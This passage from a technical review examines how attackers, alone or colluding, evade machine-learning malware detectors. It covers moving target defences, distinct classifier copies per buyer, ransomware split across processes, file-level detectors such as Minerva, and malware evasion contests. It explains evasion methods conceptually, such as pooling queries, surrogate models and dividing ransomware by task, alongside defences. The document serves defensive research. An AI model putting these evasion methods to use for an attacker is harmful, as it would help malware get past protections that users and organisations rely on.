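The experiment probably underestimates what deliberate sharing could achieve. Rashid and Such looked through the results of ordinary attacks for sets of changes that happened to recur, whereas Labaca-Castro and colleagues searched for changes that would work on many programs. The recurring changes had fooled the surrogates, but nobody had checked them against the real target before reusing them. A partner could choose to share only changes that had already worked on the target, and could add a few more as a margin of safety.

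The transfer and reuse rates also count only altered programs that had already fooled the surrogates. Suppose an attacker alters 100 programs, of which 40 fool the surrogates and 36 of those 40 evade the target. The rate is then 90%, although only 36% of the malware evaded the target. As in the MalProtect experiments, all the attacks altered feature vectors, so some successes may not correspond to working programs.

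StratDef and Morphence were harder to evade than the other two moving target defences, though an attacker with the training data and enough queries could evade both. StratDef did particularly well against transfer attacks. StratDef's designers ran this comparison, so an independent test would be more convincing. The veto vote also resisted many attacks, but both it and Morphence raised more false alarms than most of the other defences. In the earlier study, the veto vote's false positive rate reached 25% on DREBIN.

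### What a second attacker can use

General knowledge about which features to add seems to be more useful to share than a fixed set of changes. In the query attack with training data, the attacker ranks harmless features by how common they are in benign software and adds them to the malware in that order. The same ranking works for every program. On the Windows data, it cut the average number of queries by 44% compared with adding features at random.

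In the pooling formula, the ranking is part of the shared work, and each attacker still has to make the 56 queries. On AndroZoo, however, the average evasion rate was lower with the ranking than without it.

Sharing surrogate models also helps attackers, but it saves few queries when surrogates are easy to build. On AndroZoo, surrogates trained on the target's outputs for just over 100 programs gave evasion rates above 80% against nearly all the moving target defences. Sharing would help more if a defence allowed each account only a handful of queries, or if an attacker wanted to send nothing to the target before the real attack.

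Against the defences that varied their answers most, surrogates trained on those answers worked better than surrogates trained on the defences' own training data. Rashid and Such suggest that the answers capture the target's behaviour more closely, and that the larger training set may have caused the surrogates to overfit. If so, a log of queries and answers could help a partner more than a leaked training set.

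Using several surrogates also helped. The most successful transfer attack used four surrogates of different types and submitted an altered program to the target only if it fooled most of them. On the Android data, its evasion rate against most defences was above 65%, compared with about 50% for earlier methods. A single attacker trained all four surrogates in the experiment, but each member of a group could contribute one.

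The simplest thing attackers can share is a file that has already evaded the target. To measure how reliably such files keep evading detection, Rashid and Such submitted each successful example 100 times. The examples succeeded every time against every defence except StratDef. Against StratDef, examples from the transfer attack succeeded again 95% of the time on DREBIN, 65.4% on AndroZoo and 53% on the Windows data.

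StratDef's randomness therefore makes a shared file less reliable, but it also gives a group more chances. Suppose a file has a 53% chance of evading each time, and five partners submit it once each. On average, 53% of their attempts succeed, but the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.47⁵ ≈ 98%.

With a fixed classifier, all five would succeed or fail together. Randomising the answers is better protection for a defender who wants to limit total infections than for one who must prevent every intrusion. The second defender could store the first answer to each file and repeat it, so that resubmitting the file would not help an attacker. But if the first answer was wrong, everyone who submitted that file later would get the same wrong answer.

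### Finding out how a defence moves

An attacker can also learn about the defence by submitting the same inputs repeatedly and checking whether the labels change. When Rashid and Such did this 100 times, DeepMTD, MTDeep and both voting systems showed almost no variation, so an attacker could infer that a successful file would keep working. StratDef's labels varied by an average of 5.7% on DREBIN and 2.7% on the Windows data.

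The researchers then tried to find out how often Morphence replaces its models. They submitted one input 10,000 times, and its label was different between about 3,000 and 5,000 queries and again between about 7,000 and 8,000. These points are all multiples of 1,000, so they inferred that Morphence replaces its models at least once every 1,000 queries. The actual interval was 1,000 queries. An attacker who knows the interval can finish an attack before the models change.

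Attackers could usefully share this kind of knowledge, because the replacement schedule is the same for everyone who uses the system and a recipient needs no queries to benefit from it. One attacker could send all 10,000 queries and tell the rest what it learned, or ten could send 1,000 each and combine their records, provided they kept track of the order. Rashid and Such tested neither arrangement, as their attackers worked alone. On a busy service, other users' queries would make the pattern harder to see.

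A group could also send more queries between model replacements. Suppose, again for illustration, that honest users send 19 queries in the time that one account can send one without attracting attention. Of every 1,000 queries between replacements, a lone attacker then sends 50, and a group with ten accounts sends about 345. Most defences in the study took fewer than 150 queries to evade, so 345 would be ample for most of them, though 50 might be too few.

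When a moving target defence is in use, a stateful defence also cannot safely ignore exact copies of earlier queries, because repeated copies can reveal the schedule. The defender then has to distinguish the attacker's copies from those of honest users who submit the same popular program.

Rashid and Such recommend that defenders time changes independently of users' queries and assume that attackers will discover the settings. They also recommend using models of different types, checking that the defence actually varies its answers, and combining it with a stateful defence. The first two recommendations matter most against a group because they make what one member learns about the schedule less useful.

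### A different copy for each buyer

A moving target defence varies its models over time. A company that sells a classifier could instead vary it between customers. If every customer has an identical copy, any input that fools one copy fools them all, but if the copies differ, a file that evades one might not evade another. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested this idea on image classifiers in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers*. Their attacker is a buyer who can query their own copy without limit but has only one or a few chances to attack the victim's.

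Training each copy separately from a different random starting point makes the copies different, but it takes a lot of computation, and the copies may still share weaknesses. The researchers therefore developed two methods that start from one trained model and need less computation. The first adds a small component to each copy, controlled by a secret number, that creates artificial weak spots called attractors. An attacker's search drifts towards the nearest attractor, which is in a different place in each copy. The second method mixes the score for each label with the score for another label, using a different secret pairing for each copy.

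Zhang and colleagues ran three query attacks on each of two image collections and measured how often an image that fooled the attacker's copy also fooled the victim's:

| How the copies differ | Animals and vehicles | Traffic signs | Extra cost per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate training | 5.5% to 27.0% | 5.4% to 7.8% | About an hour of training and 78 MB |
| Secret pairing of labels | 20.5% to 34.0% | 7.9% to 19.8% | Almost none |
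| Attractors | 2.5% to 9.2% | 0.5% to 8.4% | 2 KB and 0.4 milliseconds per query |

The attractors also reduced accuracy, from 96.3% to 94.5% on the animals and vehicles and from 95.8% to 95.3% on the traffic signs.

Being able to make many copies matters because attackers can collude. Methods that train models jointly to have different weaknesses had produced sets of only two or six. If a company gives each buyer one of six models at random, a lone attacker has a 1 in 6 chance of holding the same model as the victim. Colluding attackers would not need to combine their models in any sophisticated way, because one of them may already hold the victim's model. For k attackers, the chance of this is 1 − (5/6)ᵏ, which is 67% for six attackers and 84% for ten.

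### Buyers who combine their copies

If every copy is unique, colluding buyers have to look for weaknesses that the copies share. Zhang and colleagues designed an attack that averages the outputs of all the colluders' copies and searches for an image that fools the average. The attacker keeps only images that also fool every individual copy. Averaging weakens the effect of each copy's attractors but preserves the weaknesses of the original model, so an image that passes both tests is more likely to fool the victim. The attack assumes a well-equipped group that has worked out the internal details of its copies.

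Zhang, Fang and Chang (2023), in *Adaptive Attractors*, found that the attacks' success rate rose gradually and linearly with the number of copies, and would reach 100% with enough of them. In the successful attacks, the attractors accounted for most of the change in score when there was one copy, but the original model accounted for more of it when there were eight.

Their improved defence changes the strength of the attractors from image to image. If M(x) is the original model's output, Aᵢ(x) is the output of buyer i's attractors and α(x) is their strength, the copy's output is proportional to

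M(x) + α(x) Aᵢ(x).

The earlier defence used the same α for every image. The adaptive defence makes α large for images close to the boundary between two labels, because attacks on those images tended to exploit the original model's own weaknesses. It also makes α large for images far from the boundary, where the original model is confident enough that strong attractors do not change the label. For images in between, α is close to zero. Varying α also disrupts the attacker's search, because the strength of the attractors changes as the attacker alters the image.

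The following results are for the animals and vehicles. The rows come from different attacks, so they do not form a single series.

| Copies held by the attackers | Original attractors | Adaptive attractors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (three query attacks) | 2.5% to 9.2% | 2.5% to 4.3% |
| Up to 10 (a second collusion attack) | Rises in a straight line | Rises much more slowly |
| Up to 40 (the averaging attack) | Rises in a straight line | Levels off at about 15% |

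In the second collusion attack, the attacker starts with an image that fools every copy and gradually moves it towards the original image while still fooling them all. This attack could not handle more than about ten copies, and Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether its success rate would have levelled off or kept rising. The limit of 15% is therefore based on one attack and one collection of images. Zhang and colleagues also did not design an attack specifically to defeat the adaptive attractors, and the history of Blacklight shows how much such attacks can matter.

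The adaptive version also made it harder for attackers to fool their own copy, an effect that the rates for one copy don't include. With one of the three query attacks, attackers fooled their own copy 94.8% of the time under the original defence, and 9.2% of those images also fooled the victim's copy, for a combined success rate of about 8.7%. Under the adaptive defence, attackers fooled their own copy 25.6% of the time, and 4.3% of those images also fooled the victim's, for a combined rate of about 1.1%. Overall accuracy was 95.1%, slightly higher than with the original attractors.

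The "colluders" need not be separate people. As Zhang and colleagues point out, one attacker could buy copies under several names.

### Classifiers installed on customers' computers

The setting of these two studies fits antivirus software well, since an attacker can test files offline on a purchased copy but may get only one attempt against a given victim. If copies differed, a file that passed every private test could still be detected on the victim's computer, and the attacker would need several copies to find a more reliable file. The studies' figures probably don't apply to antivirus software.

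One of the methods would not work with only two labels. Suppose the original model gives a program scores of a for malicious and b for benign. Mixing each score with the other gives a + αb and b + αa, which differ by (1 − α)(a − b). If α is below 1, this difference has the same sign as a − b, so every copy gives the program the same label as the original model does. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding dummy labels when a classifier has few real ones, but they did not test this.

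The attractors cannot be applied directly to malware classifiers because they detect patterns in pixel values and respond to very small changes, whereas many malware features are either present or absent. Zhang and colleagues say that other types of data would need their own version of the method. Training each copy separately would work for any kind of classifier, but a company with a million customers could not spend an hour training a copy for each.

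The image attackers also tried to change each picture as little as possible, so the altered pictures landed just across the boundary in their own copy. A malware author can add far more harmless material than necessary, which might take a program across the boundary in every copy. Success rates on other customers' copies could therefore be much higher for malware than for images.

The defence also depends on keeping the contents of each copy secret. If attackers could separate the attractors from the original model in just one copy, they could search that model for weaknesses that all the copies share. Zhang and colleagues suggest running the classifier on a server or in protected hardware, but a product that must work on any customer's computer may not be able to rely on either.

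Different copies of the classifier would also make different mistakes, so a software developer whose program set off false alarms on only some customers' computers would find the problem hard to reproduce. A loss of one or two percentage points of accuracy may be acceptable for an image classifier, but not for a malware classifier if the loss comes from extra false alarms.

How a company distributes the copies also matters. Suppose a file has an independent 3% chance of evading each copy, and an organisation has 100 computers. If every computer has a different copy, the chance that the file gets past at least one is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. If they all share one copy, the chance is 3%, but a file that succeeds then works on every computer. An organisation that fears a single intrusion would do better to use the same copy on all its computers, but a different one from other customers. In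 practice, the copies would share weaknesses, so their failures would be less independent and the difference between the two arrangements would be smaller.

Distinct copies could also help a company trace an attack. Zhang and colleagues expect an altered input to carry signs of the copy the attacker used to develop it, so a seller with records of every copy might identify the buyer. This would make sharing the file riskier, because a careless partner could expose the person who made it. The risk would be lower for an attacker who bought the product under a false name, and combining several copies might make the signs harder to detect. Designers of digital watermarks have developed codes that resist this kind of collusion. Zhang and colleagues propose adapting them to classifiers.

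## Experiments on dividing malicious behaviour among processes

The remaining form of coordination divides a program's harmful work among several processes, so a detector that judges each process separately may miss the attack.

Suppose a detector flags any process that overwrites more than 100 files in a minute, and a piece of ransomware overwrites 600 in that time. The detector would catch the ransomware if it ran as a single process. If ten processes overwrite 60 files each, the victim loses just as many files, but the detector flags none of the processes because it counts each one's files separately instead of adding them up. A threshold of 50 would catch all ten, but it would also flag a photo program that saves 80 edited pictures at once, and the attacker could switch to 15 processes that overwrite 40 files each.

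All these processes belong to one attacker, so experiments on dividing malware provide no evidence about whether separate attackers would cooperate. They do show how a defence can fail by judging each part alone, which also matters when the actions of separate attackers add up to a single harm. For example, one criminal might steal a company's passwords and another might use them to encrypt its files. Two ransomware crews with different victims gain nothing from this kind of division, because each must still do all the work on its own victim's machines.

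### Three ways of dividing ransomware

In 2019, De Gaspari and colleagues tested ransomware divided among processes against three detectors. The first, *ShieldFS* (2017), is based on the file activity of more than 2,245 applications. It measures how often a process reads, writes and renames files or lists folders, how random the written data is, and which types of file the process uses. The second, RWGuard, assesses each process on its last three seconds of activity. The third was a commercial product whose maker disclosed only that it used machine learning. *Minerva* (Hitaj, Pagnotta and colleagues, 2023), a later paper from the same group, identifies it as Malwarebytes's ransomware detector.

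De Gaspari and colleagues first simulated the division by splitting up the recorded activity of 42 ransomware samples. They tried three methods:

| Method | What each process does | Processes needed to evade ShieldFS | Processes needed to evade RWGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even division | Every task, on a share of the files | About 11,000 | About 400 |
| Division by task | One kind of operation | 20 | 64 |
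| Imitation | A mix and amount of activity typical of harmless programs | 170 | 10 |

Dividing the ransomware's operations evenly among processes reduced ShieldFS's detection rate from 98.6% to 65.5% with two processes and to 20.1% with ten. Eliminating the last few per cent took thousands more processes, which a defender could easily notice. Dividing the operations by task required fewer processes because ShieldFS had learned to recognise a combination of operations. All 383 ransomware samples in its data listed folders and read, wrote and renamed files, but only about 19% of harmless programs did all four. With four processes, one for each operation, the detection rate was about 2.5%.

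The researchers then built a prototype and ran it on a virtual machine with 33,625 files. One version divided the work by task among 18 processes. It encrypted every file, and ShieldFS flagged none of the processes. RWGuard and the commercial product also failed to detect it, though the researchers knew nothing about how the commercial product worked. Another version, which used imitation and 470 processes, also evaded all three.

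The 98.6% and 0% figures measure slightly different things. The first is ShieldFS's average accuracy on ordinary programs and ransomware, and the second is the share of the 18 processes that it flagged. De Gaspari and colleagues also had to rebuild the ShieldFS classifier from its published description, because patent issues kept them from getting the original code. Neither point casts much doubt on the result, since the same attack defeated two other detectors. But the test covered only one version of one commercial product in 2019, so it is weak evidence about current products. Real ransomware of that period was also less elaborate than this attack. WannaCry, for instance, ran several processes but did all its encryption in one.

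Dividing malware among more processes also increases the attacker's risk of discovery, unlike making more attempts as a group, which increases the chance of success. An alarm about one process can lead the defender to the others. If every process had an independent 1% chance of setting off an alarm, 18 processes would all escape 83% of the time, but 470 would all escape less than 1% of the time. Attackers who use many processes therefore need each one to look almost completely harmless.

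### Why the system-wide classifier stayed silent

ShieldFS had a second classifier that examined the combined activity of every process on the machine. It might have detected the attack, but ShieldFS ran it only when the classifiers for individual processes gave uncertain results. Those classifiers labelled each part of the divided ransomware benign with high confidence, so the system-wide classifier never ran.

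Suppose the detector in the earlier example adds up the whole machine's activity only when some process overwrites between 80 and 100 files. Seven processes that overwrite about 86 files each would trigger the count, and the detector would find all 600, but ten processes that overwrite 60 each would not trigger it.

RWGuard had the same weakness. It checked files for suspicious changes only after its process classifier had flagged a process as suspicious. Both designs save computing time and avoid false alarms by checking the combined activity of processes only when the check on individual processes finds something suspicious, so an attacker who evades the individual check avoids both. De Gaspari and colleagues did not test whether ShieldFS's system-wide classifier would have caught the ransomware if it had run all the time.

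Retraining the process classifiers only partly helps. Hitaj and colleagues note that adversarial training can counter division by task, since few harmless programs perform only one kind of operation. Imitation is much harder to counter because each process has the features of a harmless program.

### Judging files instead of processes

Ransomware has to encrypt the victim's files however many processes the attacker uses. Hitaj and colleagues' detector, Minerva, therefore keeps a record for each user file that combines what every process does to it. If ten processes each overwrite a different tenth of a document, no single process has changed much of it, but the document's record shows that all of it has changed.

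Minerva measures how much of the file the processes read and wrote, how random the data was, and how many operations and processes were involved. It takes these measurements over five lengths of time, from a quarter of a second to four seconds, and uses a separate neural network for each. It normally raises an alarm only after two suspicious periods in a row. Attackers can't easily change one feature without affecting another. For example, ransomware can make its writes look less random on average by adding harmless ones, but that increases the number of operations.

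Hitaj and colleagues measured the share of attacked files that Minerva detected. This is a stricter test than counting the ransomware programs it detected, because a detector would score well on that count even if it noticed each program only after it had encrypted nearly everything.

| Classifier | Ordinary ransomware, older samples | Ordinary ransomware, 2023–2025 | Divided ransomware | False alarms |
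|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter-second only | 97.99% | 99.65% | 99.93% | 1.66% |
| Four-second only | 99.09% | 99.67% | 99.95% | 1.09% |
| All five combined | 99.23% | 99.70% | 99.98% | 2.75% |

Monitoring files instead of processes accounts for nearly all of the improvement against divided ransomware. Combining the five classifiers added only 0.03 percentage points to the four-second classifier's detection rate, and raised false alarms from 1.09% to 2.75%. The classifiers that use shorter periods are still useful because they speed up detection. Minerva took about half a second on average to detect ransomware. In that time, typical fast ransomware can encrypt 19 files, and the fastest families about 130.

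A false alarm rate of 2.75% could be a serious problem. If it held in everyday use, harmless programs working on 1,000 user files a day would set off about 27 false alarms, each of which could suspend a program. Five people who tried a virtual machine with Minerva rated it no worse than one without it, but the trial was too small to show whether false alarms would be a serious problem in practice.

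Minerva's training data included divided ransomware of the kind it later had to detect. Variants that the researchers designed to evade it are a better test of how well it generalises, because they left most of these out of the training data. Minerva detected between 98.16% and 99.94% of the files these variants attacked, though it took an average of 1.8 seconds when the ransomware worked slowly. The researchers designed both the attacks and the defence, and they acknowledge that more sophisticated ransomware might still succeed.

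Minerva also assumes that the attacker cannot disable its monitoring, but malware with full control of the operating system could do so. *Rhea* (2026) moves the check to cloud storage. It looks for suspicious blocks of data, groups them by file, and checks whether each file still has a valid format. Grouping removed all the false alarms that occurred when Rhea checked blocks separately, and file-level accuracy was 100%. The test used only ten files, one in each of ten formats, so it is weak evidence of the false alarm rate on millions of varied documents.

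Judging files works well for ransomware because the damage is visible in them. Spyware that copies a document leaves it unchanged, and harmless programs often read whole documents too. To detect spyware divided among processes, a defender would probably have to connect the process that reads the document with the one that sends it out.

### Linking related processes

De Gaspari and colleagues suggest tracking which processes communicate and computing features for each cluster of communicating processes, but they did not build such a system. Harmless programs also communicate constantly, and a detector would have to follow many kinds of communication without slowing the computer down. Attackers can also communicate through hidden channels.

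In *Whetstones*, a technical report on malware that adapts to a detector, Luo (2026) proposes two ways of linking processes. The first groups processes that share something, such as the program that started them or the server they contact, and examines their combined activity. The second builds a graph of which processes started others, wrote files or opened connections, and looks for unusual structures. An attacker can easily change the timing of events but cannot make an effect come before its cause. Luo expects the main drawback to be grouping errors for the first method and the amount of data and computation for the second.

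Choosing what counts as a link between processes is difficult. Most programs a person opens on a desktop computer have a common ancestor, so a rule that grouped all its descendants would put a word processor, a browser and the malware together. A rule that required direct communication would miss processes that communicate through a hidden channel.

Luo tested a related method on network traffic, but did not measure either of these two on processes. The tested method examined the combined traffic of a group of connections, so an attacker could not hide a regular pattern by switching between them. It detected all 85 simulated attacks with a false positive rate of 0.10%. However, a version trained on artificial traffic flagged all the real traffic as malicious until Luo retrained it on the device it was protecting.

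### Combining alerts from many machines

In *The Shape of Alerts* (2018), Kazdagli, Caramanis and colleagues combine evidence from different computers. Their system, Shape-GD, groups machines that may have been exposed to the same threat, such as all those that visited a particular website in the past hour. Each machine runs its own detector and sends in the feature vectors that triggered alerts.

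Counting the alerts would be the simplest approach, but it requires knowing the size of the group quite precisely. Suppose each local detector flags 92.4% of infected machines and 6% of clean ones. In a group of 1,000 machines with 11 infections, the detectors would raise about 70 alerts on average, compared with 60 if no machines were infected. But a group of about 1,160 clean machines would also produce 70 alerts. Machines go offline and reports arrive late, so errors of this size in the count of machines are likely.

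Shape-GD avoids the problem by examining the feature values behind the alerts. In an example from Kazdagli and colleagues, each machine produces one number, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of −1 for clean machines or 1 for infected ones. The local detector raises an alert when the number is above zero. The average value is then about 0.53 among false alerts and about 1.29 among true alerts, whatever the size of the group. Shape-GD makes a similar comparison with many features at once.

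In a simulated attack through a compromised website, Shape-GD detected all the affected groups at a 1% false positive rate when fewer than 1.1% of the machines in a group were infected. Counting alerts performed as well only if the estimated group size was between 0.1% too low and 13.8% too high.

The researchers also used five years of records from Symantec, an antivirus company, covering 5 million computers. They grouped files that came from the same suspicious source. Shape-GD detected 84% of malicious groups with 5.8% false positives. It detected 78% of individual malicious files with 0.54% false positives, which cut false alarms from about a million to 110,000, still far too many for analysts to examine by hand.

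These tests used complete malware on each machine, not malware divided among processes. Shape-GD receives data only when a local detector raises an alert, so it would have nothing to compare if every process on every machine looked harmless. ShieldFS's system-wide classifier shares this weakness. De Gaspari and colleagues suggest looking instead for programs that behave the same way at the same time on different machines, since ransomware usually infects a whole network. They add that an attacker could evade this check by dividing the work differently on each machine.

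### Sharing information between networks

Defenders in different organisations can also share what they know. Ongun, Boboila and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Collaborative Information Sharing for ML-Based Threat Detection*, using traffic records from two universities. Their system learns what normal traffic looks like and scores how unusual each minute is. They added recorded traffic from Mirai, malware that spreads between internet-connected devices, to the first university's data. They then tested whether the second university could use the first one's experience to detect a version of Mirai that spread 128 times more slowly.

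Sharing the whole model generally led to worse detection of the slow version than sharing nothing, because normal traffic differed between the universities. For example, one blocked most traffic of a type that the other allowed internally. It worked better to share only a list of how useful each feature had been in detecting the attack. The best method also shared a statistical summary of each feature, so that the second university could use the ten features that behaved most similarly on both networks.

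This method's precision averaged 0.91 and its recall averaged 0.86, which corresponds to detecting about 54 of the 63 minutes of malicious traffic on the test day, with about five false alarms. Ongun and colleagues tested the method on one kind of malware and two networks, and they don't know how well it would work for other attacks.

Defenders who share information have a harder task than attackers who pool knowledge of one classifier, because the attackers all study the same target, while normal activity differs from one network to another. Defenders also need to trust each other, since an attacker could join the group and supply false information. Ongun and colleagues list this risk as an open problem, along with privacy and sharing among more than two parties.

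### A detector against an adapting attacker

None of these experiments shows how joint detection performs over several rounds of attack and defence. Luo built an adaptive malware agent and a detector, and ran them against each other on isolated virtual machines. The agent could change its timing, appearance and behaviour in response to pressure from the defence. It had completed its tasks undetected by four security tools running together.

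Luo's detector describes each event with eight properties, including the program, its parent, the type of destination and the time since the last event. A small language model learns which combinations are normal and flags surprising ones. Other tests check for known attack patterns and for actions at suspiciously regular intervals.

In the first round, the detector flagged 94% of the agent's events but also 52% of harmless ones. Luo had trained it on a different machine, so it didn't recognise some harmless program names and other details on the new one. Only about 2% of harmless events contained something unknown, but each of these also raised the scores of nearby events.

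Luo then trained the model on data from seven virtual machines and adjusted its thresholds using 20 minutes of harmless activity from each new machine. The detection rate was 93%, and the false positive rate after this adjustment was 3.84%. But when Luo counted alerts from all the tests together, the detector still flagged 25% of harmless events. The 3.84% rate therefore does not describe the false alarms a user of the full system would get.

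This is partly because of how the system combines evidence. The timing test alone detected 89.7% of the agent's events with 9.3% false positives. The full combination of tests detected 93%, but its false-positive rate was over two and a half times as high. Without the attack-pattern test, the combination detected 90.1% with 11.7% false positives.

The extra tests can still help when an attacker adapts. Luo found that irregular timing could defeat the timing test without slowing the attack. The language model still flagged about 9% of the attack's events as unusual, compared with 2.7% of harmless events. That difference is too small to judge a single event, but over about 350 events it meant roughly 32 unusual ones, when harmless activity would be expected to produce nine or ten. A difference that large is very unlikely to happen by chance.

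In a later experiment, Luo let variants of the agent compete to survive against a defence that killed the processes it detected. One variant, with changes to its timing and installation, completed its tasks and survived all three of its ten-minute runs, evading six patrols in each. The defence had removed every variant in an earlier round, so success against one generation did not ensure success against the next.

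In public records of attacks on 500 Windows computers, the detector found between 23% and 87% of malicious events on six targeted machines. It did worst when the attackers behaved most like ordinary users. On other machines, it flagged almost no harmless events during the training period, but 5% to 24% of them about a week after training. All these results come from one researcher, and the main experiments used an attacker he built. They concern a single adapting attacker, not a group.

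### What joint judgement costs

Luo's figures can also show how much depends on grouping the right processes. If a share q of harmless events looks unusual, and the share is higher by d for an attack, the number of events needed for reliable detection is about

N = (z₁ + z₂)² q(1 − q) / d².

Here z₁ and z₂ correspond to the permitted false alarm rate and the required detection rate. For one false alarm per million tests and 90% detection, z₁ is 4.75 and z₂ is 1.28. With q = 0.027 and d = 0.063, N is about 240.

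Now suppose an attacker divides the work equally among ten processes:

| What the defender judges | Attack events before reliable detection |
|---|---|
| Each process separately | About 2,400 (240 per process) |
| The ten processes together | About 240 |
| The ten together with harmless processes that produce nine times as many events | About 2,400 |

These results are calculated rather than measured, and they assume that events are independent. Grouping exactly the right processes cuts the number of events tenfold, but a group ten times too large gives no benefit. A defender who doesn't know which processes belong together could test many possible groups, but each test adds another chance of a false alarm.

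Query histories shared by all users have a similar problem, since they also compare unrelated customers. For processes, the additional monitoring also takes computing power. Minerva slowed file operations by about 7% on average, and by up to 35%, while following files that a detector of individual processes could have ignored.

After a detector flags a group of processes, the defender still has to decide which ones to stop. Minerva treats every process that used an attacked file during the suspicious period as ransomware, so it could mislabel a harmless program. Hitaj and colleagues suggest freezing all of these processes and asking the user which are legitimate, but they concede that this cannot be fully automated. A user who doesn't recognise the name of a backup program might stop it during an attack, when its copies of the files are most needed.

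## Evasion contests and tests on public malware scanners

The simulated attackers in the experiments so far tried only what researchers had programmed, but the human attackers in public evasion contests choose their own methods. The organisers ask winners to publish their solutions, so the contests also offer a rough test of whether shared methods help the next year's entrants.

### Three contests

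Security companies ran a malware evasion contest every year from 2019 to 2021. Entrants received 50 malicious Windows programs and altered them to evade several classifiers. They earned a point for each classifier a program evaded, as long as the program behaved as before in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running suspicious files.

| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What entrants could see | The classifiers' code and parameters | The classifiers' answers | The classifiers' answers |
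| Classifiers | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Maximum score | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Highest score | 150 | 150 | 196 |

The first contest was easy in some ways. According to Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition*, none of the three classifiers was good enough for commercial use, and two wrongly flagged more than half of harmless files. In *Shallow Security*, Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues (2019) describe how they scored all 150 points by adding harmless material to the malicious programs and placing each one inside a new program that unpacked and ran it.

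One of the classifiers was a neural network with no negative weights, a restriction meant to make it respond only to signs of malice. Adding enough harmless text still let many malicious programs evade it. Even with the restriction, the network lacked the protection against additions that a truly monotone classifier has.

In 2020 the organisers let entrants submit classifiers as well as attack them, and broke ties by the number of queries. CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020) reports that about 60 people registered but only five got a working program past any classifier. Ceschin and Botacin's team again scored 150, using 741 queries, and the runner-up scored 47. Another entrant had appeared to win with fewer queries, but the organisers then discovered that for the last five days their system had been accepting programs that crashed.

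More than 120 people registered for the 2021 contest, according to CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021), and for the first time nobody got a perfect malware score. The best entrants got between 25 and 32 of the 50 programs past all six classifiers. The 2022 contest used face recognition and phishing detection instead, according to Adversa AI's *MLSec 2022* (2022), so its scores can't be compared with the earlier malware scores.

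### Whether published solutions helped

Ceschin and Botacin belong to SECRET, a research group at the Federal University of Paraná in Brazil that entered all three malware contests. Because the group could reuse what it had learned, its results are a good test of how long a method lasts. *No Need to Teach New Tricks to Old Malware* (Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues, 2020) describes the second contest, which the team began by repeating what had worked in the first. Adding harmless material earned 44 of the 150 points, none against the strongest classifier. Placing each program inside another defeated the organisers' classifier completely, but the team had to develop new disguises for the other two.

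Evasive files from past contests may have lost their effectiveness sooner than the methods used to make them. In the team's own test, its 2020 classifier detected 88.91% of 594 evasive files from 2019. However, SECRET (2021) reported that the same classifier detected only 0.31% of evasive files from the earlier contests, most of which should have been the same 594. A different threshold might explain the gap, but the team does not discuss it. Until someone resolves the conflict, these tests are poor evidence about the value of old files.

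The results for other entrants are mixed:

| Share of the maximum score | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| First place | 100% | 65% |
| Second place | 31% | 56% |
| Third place | 29% | 38% |

The leader did worse in 2021, while the entrants just behind did better. That is what one would expect if published solutions helped those who had not written them, but several other changes could have produced the same pattern:

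- The classifiers were different, and some of the new ones were weak. One accounted for almost half of all the evasions in 2021.
- The programs were different and came in more file types, which made it harder to automate one method for all of them.
- The organisers banned the practice of hiding a program inside another that unpacks it to disk, which was the method SECRET had published.
- Twice as many people registered, so the second and third best were likely to be stronger.
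- The organisers gave hints. CUJO AI notes that its own guidance had recommended tricks that the top two entrants used in 2020.

The entrants also chose to take part. Microsoft's *Attack AI systems in Machine Learning Evasion Competition* (2021) encouraged people with little experience of malware to enter, so a low score may reflect inexperience more than a strong defence. Criminals who depend on evasion for their income might do better, or might give up sooner and look for an easier target.

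The runner-up in 2021 offers more direct evidence of reuse. In *amsqr at MLSEC-2021*, Mosquera (2021) describes using published attacks, including the universal perturbations of Labaca-Castro and colleagues, and prioritizing them over changes tailored to each program. He led for most of the contest and finished with 167 points. He does not report how many points each method earned, so the contribution of the universal perturbations is unknown.

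### What defenders learned

Publication helped defenders too. Quiring, Pirch and colleagues describe the winning classifier of 2020, which combined several kinds of model with a stateful defence, in *Against All Odds* (2020). Mosquera used their work to choose some of the file anomalies that his classifier checked for. Earlier contests had convinced him that attackers eventually evade every classifier, so he aimed to slow them down. His stateful defence compared each new file with malware already detected, using only parts of the file that are hard to change without breaking it. His classifier allowed 193 evasions, the second fewest of the six.

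Neither contest result isolates the effect of the stateful defences. In 2020, the team SECRET eventually got all 50 programs past the winning system, despite that system's query history.

Training on other people's evasive files worked badly at first. When Ceschin and colleagues added the 594 files from 2019 to their training data, the classifier detected every altered program in their test, but its false positive rate on ordinary Windows files rose from 0.1% to 78.54%. For 2021 they added only the 50 evasive files from 2020, and the false positive rate on these files was 2.57%. This classifier had the fewest evasions in the contest, 162, but SECRET found that it flagged almost all harmless software from other sources. It passed the organisers' check because their harmless files were not varied enough, so its success in the contest doesn't mean that a company could use it.

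### Knowledge and queries

The 2021 scores, which SECRET published before the official results, also show how little the number of queries mattered:

| Entrant | Score | Queries | Queries per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| SECRET (1st) | 196 | 600 | 3 |
| Mosquera (2nd) | 167 | 3,004 | 18 |
| 3rd place | 114 | 55,701 | 489 |
| 7th place | 74 | 534 | 7 |

The third-placed entrant sent 93 times as many queries as SECRET and scored 58% as much. Pooling queries with others would have done little for SECRET, whereas the third-placed entrant could have gained a great deal from SECRET's knowledge. (CUJO AI credits SECRET with two evasions per query, apparently because it counts a file sent to all six classifiers as a single query.)

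SECRET's total was low partly because the team had its own classifier to study. They used it as a surrogate, assuming that files that evaded it would usually evade the others. Every file that evaded SECRET's classifier also evaded three of the other five, and all but one or two evaded the remaining two. Such transfer was rare in the *MultiEvasion* experiment. The difference may be because SECRET rebuilt the whole file to resemble harmless software, which left a much larger margin than a minimal change would.

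Not every team had this advantage. CUJO AI says it is no coincidence that the best attackers in 2021 also submitted the best defences. In 2020, the SECRET team had written one of the three classifiers and knew another from the year before, so only the third was a true black box to them.

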